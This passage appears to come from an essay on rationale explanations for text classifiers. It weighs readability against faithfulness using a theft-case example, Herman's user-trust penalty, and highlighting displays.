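A clerk who has to decide whether the classifier's prediction is right for one case has limited time to read and needs the evidence in context, including any "not" that reverses its meaning. The word "iPhone" alone is little help. Readability is therefore important, and the best measure is how quickly and accurately clerks catch the classifier's mistakes.

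*Towards Detecting Harmful Agendas in News Articles* (2023) found that BERT was about as accurate with FRESH's scattered rationales as with full articles. It was harder to tell whether the rationales were useful to people. The researchers measured how many of the selected content words people had also marked, but people had marked one to three whole sentences, while FRESH picked words from all over the article. The rationales seemed meaningful to the researchers, who concluded that they needed better human tests.

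A defendant may want to challenge a model's decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes two grounds for doing so, that the model ignored something important or that the highlighted words don't justify the decision. Both require a rationale that the defendant can understand. Faithfulness is just as important. If the word "iPhone" alone decided the case but the rationale shows "He stole an iPhone", the defendant will argue about whether he stole it and never learn the actual reason. Unlike the developer, he sees only one rationale, so he can't discover the pattern from other cases.

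Suppose a case report says that a defendant accused of theft had paid for the phone. With the predict-select-verify method, he could mark "had paid for" as evidence for "no theft" and check whether the predictor gives that answer. If it still predicts "theft" from those words, he has a specific objection to raise. With a system like FRESH, if "had paid for" is missing from the rationale, he knows that the predictor never received it.

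### A constraint, a separate score or a different display

Developers can act on readability in at least three ways. This table shows each one for the theft sentence, with an invented readability rating.

| Method | What the user sees | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on the selection | He stole an iPhone | He stole an iPhone |
| Separate score | stole iPhone room (readability: 2.2 out of 5) | stole iPhone room |
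| Different display | He **stole** an **iPhone** in the **room** | stole iPhone room |

The objection to rewarding readability is much stronger for explanations of an existing classifier than for selector-predictor systems. In a selector-predictor system, a constraint such as the contiguity penalty changes the predictor's input, so the rationale still accurately reports what the predictor received. If the constraint applies only to an explanation of an existing classifier, it changes the report but not the classifier, so adding "He" and "an" could make the report less accurate.

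Herman suggests a constraint that would at least make the compromise visible. Herman's explanations are simplified models that make their own predictions, so an extra term can penalize them for disagreeing with the user:

C_user Σ (y_user(x_i) − ŷ_expl(x_i))²

Here y_user is what the user expects, ŷ_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C_user, between 0 and 1, is how much the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the classifier gives "He bought an iPhone in the room" a 0.94 probability of theft and the user expects 0.05. A faithful explanation would predict 0.94. If C_user is 0.5 and a second squared-error term penalizes any difference from the classifier, the total penalty is lowest when the explanation predicts 0.64. The explanation has moved towards the user's mistaken expectation of the classifier, and a higher C_user would move it further.

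Herman also proposes separating the two goals. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can and test it without users, then adapt it for readers. For a rationale, that could mean ranking the words by importance and testing the ranking before deciding how to present it.

Reporting readability as a separate score doesn't change which words are selected, and it shows users what they are giving up. Jain and colleagues did this by reporting readability next to workers' accuracy. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) also reports fluency separately from usefulness and completeness, for three systems on 100 film reviews. People rated its own system, SSR, the most fluent (4.20), followed by WSEE (4.05) and Inter_RAT (3.88). The systems ranked in the same order on usefulness and completeness, so the fluency ratings didn't change the ranking here. When ChatGPT rated fluency,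 Inter_RAT (4.02) came ahead of WSEE (3.96). The difference is small, but the change in order is a reason to check automatic fluency ratings against human ones.

Herman's objection about publication also applies to separate scores for readability and faithfulness. If reviewers prefer papers with high readability scores, researchers will design systems to get them.

Scattered words can be easier to follow when they are highlighted inside the full sentence, as *This Reads Like That* does. Its system classifies a text by how similar it is to stored training examples. To find the important words, it repeatedly removes the word whose removal lowers this similarity most. After ten removals, it highlights the smallest group of words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop, wherever they are in the sentence. Because the full sentence keeps the display readable, the method doesn't need to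 select neighbouring words.

Changing the display can also correct some misreadings. Schuff and colleagues showed importance as a bar above each word, which removed the effect of word length. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the predicted distortions, which removed the gradual change in ratings during the study but created a new distortion related to word length. Neither method fixed most of the other problems.

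For a sentence or a short paragraph, showing the selected words in their sentences, with a note about the unmarked words, seems best for both the clerk and the defendant. This is harder with long documents. A 10% rationale for an average Evidence Inference article would contain about 476 tokens, and if these were scattered, showing each one in its sentence could reproduce most of the article. A clerk might then be better off with a system that has to select a few connected passages, even if its predictor is slightly less accurate.
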